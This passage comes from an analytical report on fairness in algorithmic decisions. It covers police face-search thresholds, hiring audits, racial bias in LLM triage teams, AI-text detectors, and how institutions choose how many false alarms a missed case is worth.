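| Quantify the aim | 0.85, if the limit on false positives is 1% overall | It finds the most suspects of the settings within the limit |
| Distrust the number | None of them yet | The test used good pictures and didn't follow what happened to the people listed |
| Report by subgroup | 0.9, or 0.85 if the limit is 2% for every group | The worst group's false positive rate is 0.0%, 1.2% or 9.9% |
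| Weigh errors by cost | 0.85 for most plausible costs | The next step down adds more false positives than hits |
| Equalise error rates | 0.9 for false positives, 0.8 for hits | The two error rates are most nearly equal at opposite ends |

Error-rate parity supports a different threshold depending on which error is compared. At a threshold of 0.9, no search returns a false positive, but the software finds 99.0% of Asian men and only 83.0% of Black men. At 0.8, it finds between 98.6% and 99.6% of every group, but false positives range from none to one search in ten, depending on the group. Parity in false positives matters more, because being missed rarely harms a suspect. A victim might disagree if the police failed to identify an attacker, and missed matches could harm Black victims most if their attackers are also more often Black.

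The laboratory's own standard would probably allow a setting of 0.85. It counts a system as equitable if the groups don't differ, if the difference isn't statistically significant, or if the difference has no consequence for the people involved. At 0.85, the differences in false positives weren't statistically significant. That is a weak reason for calling the setting fair, because a test with fewer volunteers would be less likely to find a significant difference. Black women's rate of 1.2% still implies about seven false positives, while Black men and both white groups had none.

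### The threshold goes up and comes back down

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, 15 months before the public did, and ordered a higher threshold, according to Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the National Police Chiefs' Council reversed the decision the next month. The council accepted in its own documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but said the change had badly damaged "operational effectiveness".

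Police forces had some reason to complain. The test suggests that raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would hardly change the number of leads. If half of searches had a true match, the share returning any candidate would fall from about 51% to 46%. In practice it fell by three quarters. True matches may score much lower with blurred pictures, so that the new threshold discarded many of them. Or the old threshold may have been well below 0.8, and most of the lost leads were wrong. The published figures are consistent with both explanations, although they would justify opposite decisions about the threshold.

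Police could have told them apart by checking how many of a random sample of the lost leads named the right person. A count of leads can't do this, because it goes up by one whether the candidate is the offender or a stranger. The case fits Krijger's warning about organisations choosing the measure that suits what they already value, since the chiefs had both a test of bias and a count of leads and acted on the count.

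The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists which threshold is now in use, but published figures give some indication. The government's *Summary* puts the hit rate at "over 99%" at the police's operational setting, and in the laboratory's results only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower reach that. At 0.75, the false positive rate was 13.1% overall and 38.5% for Black women. The *Summary* gives no false positive rate for the operational setting and describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". More recent figures also suggest that the setting is no stricter than before. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, cites inspectors' figures showing that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match.

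ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the data regulator about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Police and crime commissioners, who are elected to oversee forces, complained through their association (APCC, 2025) that police had deployed the system without adequate safeguards. They said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this owed more to luck than design.

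### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

The Home Office's main answer is that people, not the software, make the decisions. A trained operator looks at the candidates the software returns, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. Officers must treat a match as intelligence and look for other evidence before they act. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match.

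These checks probably prevent many mistakes. A false candidate whom the operator rejects may suffer no harm, which would justify a lower threshold than the test figures alone suggest. But the laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't measure how well operators do. Their task is also hard, since the software selects people who look like the suspect. Even good checks can leave the disparity in place. If operators rejected nine in ten false candidates from every group, the rate would fall from 9.9% to about 1% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.01% for white women, so the rate for Black women would still be about 100 times the rate for white women.

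In December 2025 the Home Office said it had asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used the system. Earlier that year the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to check images against the database before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

The inspectors' report appeared in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes the finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some didn't make enough enquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that users had uploaded pictures that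 were blurred or showed several faces, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

These findings undermine the argument that human review makes the threshold unimportant, though they don't show how often the checks fail. The argument depends on operators and investigators being reliable everywhere, and some investigators didn't know the basic rule. Poor records make the problem harder to measure. CaraComp reports that police don't always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that the data regulator had already audited five forces and found weaker compliance for retrospective searches than for live ones.

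### The replacement and the new law

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 (the scale differs from Cognitec's), the software found every person who was in the database and returned nobody for those who weren't. This removes the trade-off that divided the five views, at least on these pictures.

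The gaps can return at other settings. At a lower threshold, the false positive rate was 5.0% overall, 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the differences by ethnicity weren't statistically significant. At a much higher threshold, the software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. Even at the best setting, finding no false positives among 60 Black women doesn't rule out an actual rate of several per cent, because the group is so small. The laboratory also warns that picture quality can shift the scores, which might force police to change the threshold.

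A test of a live system follows the same pattern. *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, by Science & Technology in Policing, summarises the laboratory's evaluation of Corsight software, which police published in March 2026. The evaluation covered thresholds of 63, 55 and 50, with watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 people. Differences between groups weren't significant at 63 or 55, but the summary doesn't include that finding for 50. A false match in a live system can harm a different person, because police may stop a passer-by who isn't on any list. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, says police detained him for 30 minutes after live cameras misidentified him, and he is suing the Metropolitan Police.

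Calling an algorithm biased or unbiased without giving its threshold is therefore misleading. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) described the new retrospective algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" without giving a threshold. Forces will be able to adopt it from 2027. The Home Office had expected it to be in use in 2026, so police have been using the old one for longer than planned.

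The same announcement promised a law on police use of facial recognition, with compulsory independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), a single body would take over and expand the work of existing regulators. The law would fill a gap, since the inspectors found that no comprehensive law governs the technology.

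Compulsory testing wouldn't have prevented the 2024 reversal, because the chiefs already had the test results when they made it. A rule would also have to specify who sets the threshold, what evidence they need to lower it, and whether they must publish it. The Home Office's announcement leaves these questions open. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plans but asks who will judge whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and whether the new watchdog will have enough money and expertise. When the statement appeared on 17 November 2026, the government had not yet laid the bill before Parliament.

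## What averages have hidden in hiring, health care, education and social media

In the police face-search test, calculating error rates separately for each group changed which threshold looked best. It is hard to tell how often this happens elsewhere, because researchers are more likely to publish audits that find a gap. One of the few studies that ran the same test on hundreds of separate decisions and counted the failures is about hiring.

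### Hiring tools that pass on average

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. All went through pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. To build a model for a client, pymetrics compared how at least 50 current employees in the role played the games with how random people in its database did. The model then either recommended an applicant or didn't, and a human was unlikely to consider anyone it didn't recommend.

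US regulators compare groups by their impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Every other group also passed, and researchers at pymetrics had published the same conclusion earlier.

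US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, however. An invented example with two jobs shows why this matters:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 200 of 400 (50%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 0.71 for white applicants |
| Finance job | 240 of 400 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Both jobs | 440 of 800 (55%) | 440 of 800 (55%) | 1.00 |

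When Bommasani and colleagues tested the real positions one at a time, 10.6% failed for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. The failing positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants'. If the models had recommended both groups as often as the most selected group at each position, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. The shortfall for Black applicants was 29 percentage points at the failing positions, compared with 5.8 points in the pooled figures. Some of the shortfall is probably due to chance, because the comparison is always with whichever group happened to do best.

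In the published results, only 0.5% of positions failed for white applicants, which suggests that the failing positions mostly disappeared among those that passed, rather than cancelling each other out. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, described a slightly different pattern to Dunham (2026) in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. She said it was roughly like a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and rejects it for finance jobs.

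New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, relies on independent bias audits to regulate hiring algorithms. The city's guidance describes an audit that uses a vendor's data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all the data before calculating the ratios. An auditor who followed it could pass a tool that fails in one job in ten. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to calculate the ratio for each position instead. This would matter to employers because, in Bana's view, they bear the legal risk rather than the vendor.

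The impact ratio also has weaknesses. If a tool selects 90% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.89, comfortably above the usual threshold of 0.8, even though the second group is rejected twice as often. The ratio also ignores whether applicants could do the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of that, so they can't say how many of the rejections were mistakes. They also don't know whom the employers eventually hired. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, and all the data come from one vendor, whose games may work differently from software that reads CVs.

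The pooled selection rate also hides what happens to individuals. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each rejection were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four, but 10% were. This comparison is rough because some positions reject more applicants than others, but a more careful version also found more repeated rejections than expected. The models use the same stored games, so someone who plays badly once may be rejected by several employers. A report broken down by race and position would not show this, because the people affected need not share any recorded trait.

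### Equal accuracy with unequal care

Reporting by subgroup also fails if it uses the wrong metric. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether teams of language models treat emergency patients differently by race. They wrote versions of 120 real cases that differed only in the word giving the patient's race. Each team had five copies of one model, which first judged the case separately and then discussed it for two rounds, before a final step turned their answers into a decision. Combining five models with four ways of sharing answers made 20 teams, and each team went through the cases three times.

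One decision was how urgently the patient needed care, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In 57 of the 60 runs, the team rated the Black versions as more urgent on average than the white ones, and in the other three there was no difference. The average gap for each team was between 0.019 and 0.069 levels. Urgency levels are whole numbers, so even a gap of 0.05 means that changing one word moves, on balance, five patients in 100 up a full level.

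An ordinary audit that compared accuracy by race would probably have missed this. Each model's average error, measured against the urgency levels in the hospital records, differed by no more than 0.034 levels between the Black and white versions. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so rating some Black patients as more urgent often brought the models' ratings closer to the hospital's.

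This effect is the opposite of that of the health algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for illness and overlooked sick Black patients. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra urgency depends on a label instead of the patient's condition and takes staff time away from others who are waiting, though some readers may see it as a welcome correction.

Telling the final step to be fair, or removing racial words at that point, changed a team's gap by at most about 0.02 levels, because the copies had already turned their different judgements into numbers. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. Removing the patient's race before the first copy read the case made the versions identical, so the gap closed completely, and accuracy hardly changed. This is an easy decision for a hospital, though real records may contain other clues to race.

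Wang and colleagues conclude that teams move bias around without removing it, but their results are more mixed, since discussion reduced the original gap in seven of the 20 teams. The 57 runs are also weaker evidence than 57 separate experiments, because they reuse the same 120 cases and five models. All the cases came from one source, and none of the teams was treating real patients.

### A college warning system that moved its errors

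The hospital could remove the cause of its gap because it controlled the models' inputs. Colleges that buy software to identify struggling students often can't change the model, so they can only adjust its scores. McConvey and colleagues tested six ways of adjusting scores on a model they built to resemble such software. They used records from an Ontario college and set aside 42,138 of them for the final test.

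Before the fixes, the model was right about 84% of the time. But among students who went on to struggle, it missed 56% of women and 41% of men, and 56% of international students and 44% of domestic ones. A college that saw only the overall accuracy might assume that most students who needed help were on its list.

Here is what four of the fixes did to the groups they were supposed to treat more equally:

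| Fix | Groups | Struggling students missed | Successful students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Domestic / international | 43.8% / 56.3% | 7.9% / 1.9% |
| Change uncertain cases near the threshold | Domestic / international | 38.4% / 58.2% | 11.7% / 1.7% |
| Correct predictions that seem biased | Domestic / international | 43.8% / 77.3% | 7.9% / 1.0% |
| Flag about half of each group | Domestic / international | 16.4% / 8.7% | 37.1% / 50.0% |
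| None | Women / men | 56.1% / 40.6% | 3.4% / 6.9% |
| Switch selected predictions to equalise mistaken flags | Women / men | 83.7% / 73.4% | 0.2% / 0.5% |

The last fix nearly eliminated the gap between women and men in mistaken flags, but it took thousands of students off the list, including many who needed help. Flagging half of each group found most of the struggling students, but advisers couldn't have contacted so many people. The two fixes missing from the table changed few predictions or none. All six worked from scores the model had already produced, so they had little new information to help tell struggling students from successful ones and could mostly only exchange one error for another.

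The fix for "biased" predictions changed 706 results, all for international students. The published rates imply that roughly 580 of these students went on to struggle, and the fix had removed them from a list that might have brought them help. It treated international students, the smaller group, as disadvantaged, although they already received more predictions of success.

McConvey and colleagues chose that rule when they adapted the method, so the result isn't a fair test of every version of the method. When they redefined the disadvantaged group as the one with fewer predictions of success, this fix changed nothing. The fix for uncertain cases then narrowed the gap in predictions of success from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but it raised the share of struggling domestic students who were missed from 43.8% to 49.9%. Both fixes treat a prediction of success as favourable, even for a student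 who needs help.

The subgroup figures should therefore change the college's decision, but not in the way the fixes assume. The college could lower the threshold for the groups it misses most and pay for more advisers, or ask the vendor for a better model. The study can't show how much either would help, because it used past records from one college and didn't track what happened after an adviser called. It also counts students as struggling if they transferred or left for financial reasons.

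### Harmful views and the people who see them

These rates all at least count people or applications, whereas Meta's prevalence metric counts views. It is the number of views of harmful content divided by the number of views of all content. Meta's surveys of teenagers about their experiences on its services come closer to measuring what a parent would want to know.

Prevalence, the share of views that are of harmful content, can be accurate and still hide how many people see that content and how often. Suppose that 0.05% of views are harmful and each teenager sees 2,000 posts a week (both figures are invented). Teenagers then see an average of one harmful post a week. If harmful posts reach them at random, about 63% will see at least one that week. If the platform shows all the harmful posts to the same 1% of teenagers, each of those teenagers will see 100. Prevalence is 0.05% in both cases,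 but the first requires reducing harmful content everywhere and the second requires urgent help for a small group.

Prevalence can also fall without anyone being safer. If the platform persuades teenagers to watch twice as many harmless videos, and they see the same number of harmful ones, prevalence nearly halves. A KPI for the share of teenagers who saw something harmful in the past week wouldn't improve.

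Surveys can also be inaccurate, because teenagers may forget what they saw or disagree about what counts as harmful, and those who had a bad experience may be more willing to answer. Survey results may also differ from prevalence because surveys can cover private messages and posts that upset people without breaking any rule. A company could find out how much of the difference comes from the choice of unit by counting harmful views and affected users over the same week, using the same definition of harm. It should then publish the number of affected users by age, along with how many saw harmful content repeatedly.

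### AI-text detectors, three years on

Some gaps between groups have shrunk since researchers first reported them. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven tools meant to detect AI-written text on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the tools wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. Many detectors look for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025), asking ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more native greatly reduced the false flags. Students who wrote their own essays could therefore lower their risk of being flagged by having AI rewrite them.

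In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran the same essays through a newer commercial detector, Plagramme. It wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is much better than in 2023, but an institution using it on similar essays would still wrongly accuse almost a quarter of the exam-takers. Al Ali and colleagues also tested Czech essays, and the detector flagged 2% of those by non-native writers and 1% of those by native children. Learners of Czech make more grammatical mistakes, which makes their writing less predictable, so the explanation for the English gap doesn't apply to Czech.

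Other retests have found large differences between tools. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic writing by non-native speakers from before ChatGPT. The false positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%, with an average of about 50% that doesn't describe any of the 13. The study had no native writers for comparison, but it included a professionally edited version of each document. Editing lowered one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%, so better English doesn't reliably protect a writer. Commercial tools may do better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, reports error rates near zero for the detector Pangram, while open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text.

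*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides the best evidence of a gap disappearing. The researchers ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost no essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT, and they found no evidence that its false positive rate differed for international applicants or people who had taken an English test. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, but the dates of those early essays are good evidence that humans wrote them. The researchers counted only flags that the tool made with high confidence, so a university that acts on weaker flags can't assume the same result.

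In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The earlier essays suggest that most of this difference came from how often the two groups used AI, which the programme had banned, so the flag rates alone don't show that the tool was biased.

Many universities allow some use of AI, and there the problem may persist in a different form. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that, after light AI editing, Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts and GPTZero 38–49%. A student who writes an essay in her own language and translates it with AI is at particular risk of being flagged. Whether that flag is an error depends on her university's rules, so no laboratory can give one false positive rate for every university.

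### Gaps that hold up and gaps that don't

Plagramme still had a large gap on the original essays, so GPTZero's result doesn't show that the 2023 finding was a fluke. The results probably differ because of the tools, their settings and the kind of writing. Text length may be another reason. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detector company Turnitin reported that non-native writers had significantly more false positives only in texts of under 300 words. A university should therefore test the detector version it uses on essays of the length it receives.

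Other gaps disappear because they were probably due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues could test 748 positions for Hispanic applicants, and 46 failed. After they corrected for testing so many positions, only six failed. For Black applicants, the correction reduced the number of failures from 136 to 82 out of 772 positions. An employer who investigated every uncorrected failure would have wasted some effort, though regulators don't have to apply the same correction when they choose whom to investigate.

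A detector can also produce no false positives by chance. Plagramme wrongly flagged none of 29 Czech essays by advanced non-native writers, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* mentions a study in which 160 genuine student assignments produced no false positives, but that is too few to rule out a rate of 1%. Vanderbilt University had submitted around 75,000 papers to Turnitin in a year. At the company's stated false positive rate of about 1%, it could expect some 750 false accusations if students had written all the papers themselves. That estimate, which used only the overall rate and the number of papers, was enough for the university to switch the detector off.

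Wang and colleagues found a gap between men and women during their teams' discussions but not in the final decisions. When the copies shared answers through a central member, the recommendations for scans changed in ten cases, always in favour of men. Ten changes in the same direction would be unlikely to occur by chance in a single planned test, but the researchers examined several kinds of care at several stages, which made such a result more likely. The shift also did not appear in the final decisions, so it gives a hospital a reason to run more tests but not to treat anyone differently.

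A small group can provide convincing evidence when the gap is large. McConvey and colleagues tested their model on only 42 students whose gender was recorded as unknown, a category that includes non-binary students. The published rates imply that 18 of them succeeded and that the model correctly predicted success for 12 of those 18, or 67%, compared with 97% of successful women. Even with so few students, the true rate is probably below 85%. The college recorded only 154 such students in 15 years of data, about ten a year, so an adviser could speak to each of them without using the model.

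## Who decides how many false alarms a missed case is worth

If a college tells its advisers to call every student whose risk of failing is above 20%, it has decided that missing a struggling student is as bad as making four needless calls. Perhaps nobody at the college ever said so, and the advisers might object if someone did. Somebody still made the decision, even if it was only a programmer who kept the software's default setting.

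### Reading the ratio off a threshold

The rule that sets a threshold from how bad each kind of error is also works backwards. Someone for whom *t* is the best threshold must think that one miss is as bad as (1 − *t*) / *t* false alarms. A threshold of 1%, for example, implies that one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms.

Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, reason in a similar way about American courts that jail people before trial to prevent crime. In a study of COMPAS, even the highest-risk defendants had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one such offence. If it does so, it treats the offence as at least as bad as forty months in jail. (All forty months count, because the law presumes these defendants innocent and forbids punishing them before trial.)

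Few people seem to hold that view when they imagine being both the person jailed and the victim. Stevenson and Mayson asked people how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of various crimes. The median respondent equated a burglary with one day in jail, a robbery with three days and an aggravated assault with a month. By that standard, a month's detention is justified only if it is almost certain to prevent an aggravated assault. The answers varied little by race, sex, class, or experience of jail or crime. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts give less weight to the welfare of the accused than to that of possible victims.

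Outsiders often don't know the threshold, as with the British police's face searches, but they can still use a confusion table to work out how many false alarms a miss must be worth for the system to be justified. A system should do less harm than flagging nobody, so a miss must be worth at least as many false alarms as there are false positives per true positive. It should also do less harm than flagging everybody, so a miss must be worth no more false alarms than there are true negatives per false negative. In the first welfare example, with 40 true positives, 95 false positives, 10 false negatives and 855 true negatives, a miss must be worth between 2.4 and 85.5 false alarms. If the office's managers say that a missed fraud is only as bad as one false accusation, they should switch the system off, because flagging nobody would do less harm.

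### What officials chose in Philadelphia

Philadelphia's probation department set a ratio openly. Its officers each supervised 150 to 200 people, far too many to watch closely, so it asked researchers to predict who would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes how the researchers pressed officials for a number, and the officials agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm. They thought a false alarm would mainly lead the department to provide extra services, which might be a good idea anyway.

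Berk and colleagues used a random forest, a method that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, and adjusted it to reflect the officials' ratio. They compared it with ordinary logistic regression on the same 30,000 cases, 322 of which led to a charge. The last two rows below are calculated from their counts:

| | Flag nobody | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future charges predicted | 0 | 1 | 137 |
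| Future charges missed | 322 | 321 | 185 |
| False alarms | 0 | 1 | 1,764 |
| Total cost if a miss counts as 10 false alarms | 3,220 | 3,211 | 3,614 |
| Total cost if a miss counts as 20 false alarms | 6,440 | 6,421 | 5,464 |

The forest found many more of the future charges, but at the officials' own ratio it did more harm than flagging nobody. This happened because Berk and colleagues adjusted it until false alarms outnumbered misses by about ten to one (the final figure was 9.5). That ratio measures how often the errors happen, not how bad each one is. The four counts imply that the forest is worth using only if a miss is as bad as 12.9 to 151 false alarms. On a separate test sample, the minimum was 14.9.

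The department may still have been right to want the random forest. If extra supervision does little harm, the officials may really have thought a missed case was worth well over 13 false alarms, and "ten" understated their view. The comparison with regression is also unfair, because the regression apparently kept the usual 50% threshold. Someone should have shown the officials the weighted error totals and asked whether they still wanted a ratio of ten.

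A later version predicted a wider range of serious offences, including robbery and sexual crimes. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) reports that the department's leaders again started with a ratio of ten, but the resulting model flagged far more people than the roughly 15% of the caseload that officers could supervise as high-risk. After several attempts, the department settled on a model with 11,700 false positives and 4,468 false negatives. Barnes and Hyatt describe the ratio of these counts, 2.6, as the cost ratio. The model also had 7,112 true positives and 96,655 true negatives, so it is better than flagging nobody or everybody at any cost ratio from 1.6 to 21.6, a range that includes both 2.6 and the original ten.

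The officials in this account ran out of staff, and nothing suggests that they came to care less about victims. A department in that position should report how many false alarms it thinks a missed case is worth separately from how many it has the staff to investigate. Otherwise a budget cut will look like a change in values, and nobody will ask for the money to be restored.

The officials also decided how much weight to give harms that other people would bear. A probationer under closer supervision may be more likely to get caught missing an appointment, which can lead to prison, and might not agree that a false alarm mainly wastes staff time.

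### Asking the public about trials

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He treated the false positive, a wrongful conviction, as the worse error. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

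Most Americans don't share his view. Garrett and Mitchell, in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, report seven surveys with more than 12,000 respondents in total. 61% said wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals do equal harm to society, 25% said wrongful convictions do more, and 14% said wrongful acquittals do more. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents chose "equally bad". Taken literally, that answer implies convicting anyone who is more likely guilty than not.

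Garrett and Mitchell also asked people to divide 100 wrong verdicts between the two errors. The average answer was 39 wrongful convictions and 61 wrongful acquittals, and the median was 50 of each. These figures don't show how much worse people consider one error than the other, and reading them that way would repeat the mistake made in Philadelphia. If someone thinks both errors are equally bad, every split does the same total harm, so they have no reason to prefer 50:50. Anyone who thinks wrongful convictions are even slightly worse should choose 100 wrongful acquittals and no wrongful convictions. People who chose something in between were probably expressing a sense of balance, or a belief that no court could avoid either error completely.

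These views affect verdicts. In one study of mock jurors who saw the same evidence, 58% of those who most wanted to avoid wrongful acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25% of those who most wanted to avoid wrongful convictions.

### Asking patients about screening

In medical screening, the same person may benefit from a correct result and suffer from a false one, so it makes particular sense to ask patients. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked people to choose between two versions of a bowel scan. The enhanced version found 95% of cancers instead of 85%, which meant one extra cancer per 5,000 people screened. Its false positive rate varied randomly between questions and was up to 85 percentage points higher than the standard scan's. From each person's answers, the researchers worked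 out the largest increase they would accept. A second round asked about polyps, growths that can turn into cancer.

| False positives accepted | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, per extra cancer found | 4,250 | 2,750 to more than 4,250 |
| Professionals, per extra cancer found | 1,250 | 750 to 2,250 |
| Patients, per extra polyp found | 22 | 6 to 26 |
| Professionals, per extra polyp found | 6 | 2 to 10 |

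The survey included 72 patients and 50 professionals. The median patient accepted 4,250 false positives to find one more cancer. This was the most the survey offered, so the true figure could be higher. A false positive leads to a colonoscopy, and the patients had heard that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel, so the median patient accepted eight or nine perforations for each additional cancer found.

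Participants accepted far more false positives to find one extra cancer than to find one extra polyp, and much of that gap comes from how much rarer cancers are. The median participant accepted a rise in the false positive rate of 45 percentage points for cancer and 15 points for polyps. Polyps are 125 times as common as cancers, so the same rise in the rate produces far fewer false positives per extra polyp found. The interviewers showed people both percentages and counts. If people paid more attention to the percentages, the ratio partly reflects how common the disease is rather than how much they fear it.

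Answers also vary widely when studies ask about false positives per life saved instead of per cancer found. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* found that people would accept 205 false positives per life saved, and cites a breast screening study in which the figure was 48. The review *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* summarises a survey of 479 Americans in 2000, in which 63% would accept 500 or more false positives per life saved and 37% would accept 10,000 or more.

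Some people won't trade benefits against harms. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 people in the UK to choose between screening programmes with different benefits and harms, or no screening. About a quarter of the participants weighed benefits against harms. About two thirds belonged to a group that strongly favoured screening, and the researchers' model predicts that 76–92% of this group would accept a programme that had only harms. A ratio of harms to benefits may not describe what this group wants. They may value the reassurance of a test, or not believe that a test could be useless.

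### Choosing between classifiers

Few people can say what number of false alarms equals a miss, but many can look at two sets of results and say which they prefer. A technique called metric elicitation, which Hiranandani and colleagues introduced in 2019, works out the number from such choices. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, extend it to include a system's price or speed. For a system with two kinds of error, their search works like this:

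1. Give misses a weight between 0 and 1, and give false alarms the rest. A weight of 0.9 means that one miss is as bad as nine false alarms.
2. Take five evenly spaced weights, starting with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and build the classifier that would be best at each.
3. Show a doctor the results of each neighbouring pair and ask which she prefers. Five classifiers require four comparisons.
4. Keep the half of the range that contains her preferred weight.
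5. Take five new weights within that half and repeat until the range is narrow enough.

If her true weight is 0.9, the first round narrows the range to between 0.5 and 1, and the second to between 0.75 and 1. After ten rounds, or 40 comparisons, the range is about a thousandth wide. The method runs a separate search for each extra feature, so a two-class system with two extra costs takes 120 comparisons.

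Bhateja and colleagues tested the extension only on synthetic data, with a simulated respondent who had fixed weights and always answered consistently. Their method recovered those weights almost exactly, so the search works when its assumptions hold. A real doctor would get tired long before the 120th comparison, and one careless answer can discard the half of the remaining range that contains her true weight.

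The search also becomes less useful at extreme ratios. Even a final weight range as narrow as 0.999 to 1 includes every ratio above 999, so it couldn't distinguish Boone's professionals from his patients. Searching over the ratio's logarithm would work better for screening, because each step would multiply the ratio instead of adding to the weight. The method could still help a clinic that needs only a rough answer, with ten or so comparisons, some repeated to check for consistency.

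### Requiring a reason

The EU's AI Act lets the company that provides a system decide how many false alarms a missed case is worth, but requires it to justify its metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examine what this means for software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One app has a claimed accuracy of 99.8%, but melanoma is so rare that a program that flagged nobody could score about as well.

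A developer could multiply the penalty for a missed melanoma by some factor. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using any such factor assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists reject. The developer could instead report the share of melanomas found and the share of flags that are correct separately. But it would then have to set a minimum for each, which again requires weighing missed cases against false alarms.

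The acceptable level also depends on how a hospital uses the software. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should find melanomas at least as well as the dermatologist does. If it helps family doctors who would otherwise rely on their own eyes, a less accurate system could still be an improvement. The provider therefore can't fully justify a ratio without knowing who will use the system and what they would do without it.

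The Act requires providers to write down their reasons, which gives an auditor something to challenge. It doesn't require them to consult patients. Most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance, although melanoma software would probably need an outside assessment as a medical device. A company could comply by writing that it chose a standard metric because others use it. Regulators could also ask what the ratio is, who chose it, and how the result would change if it were halved or doubled.

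### What AI companies have chosen

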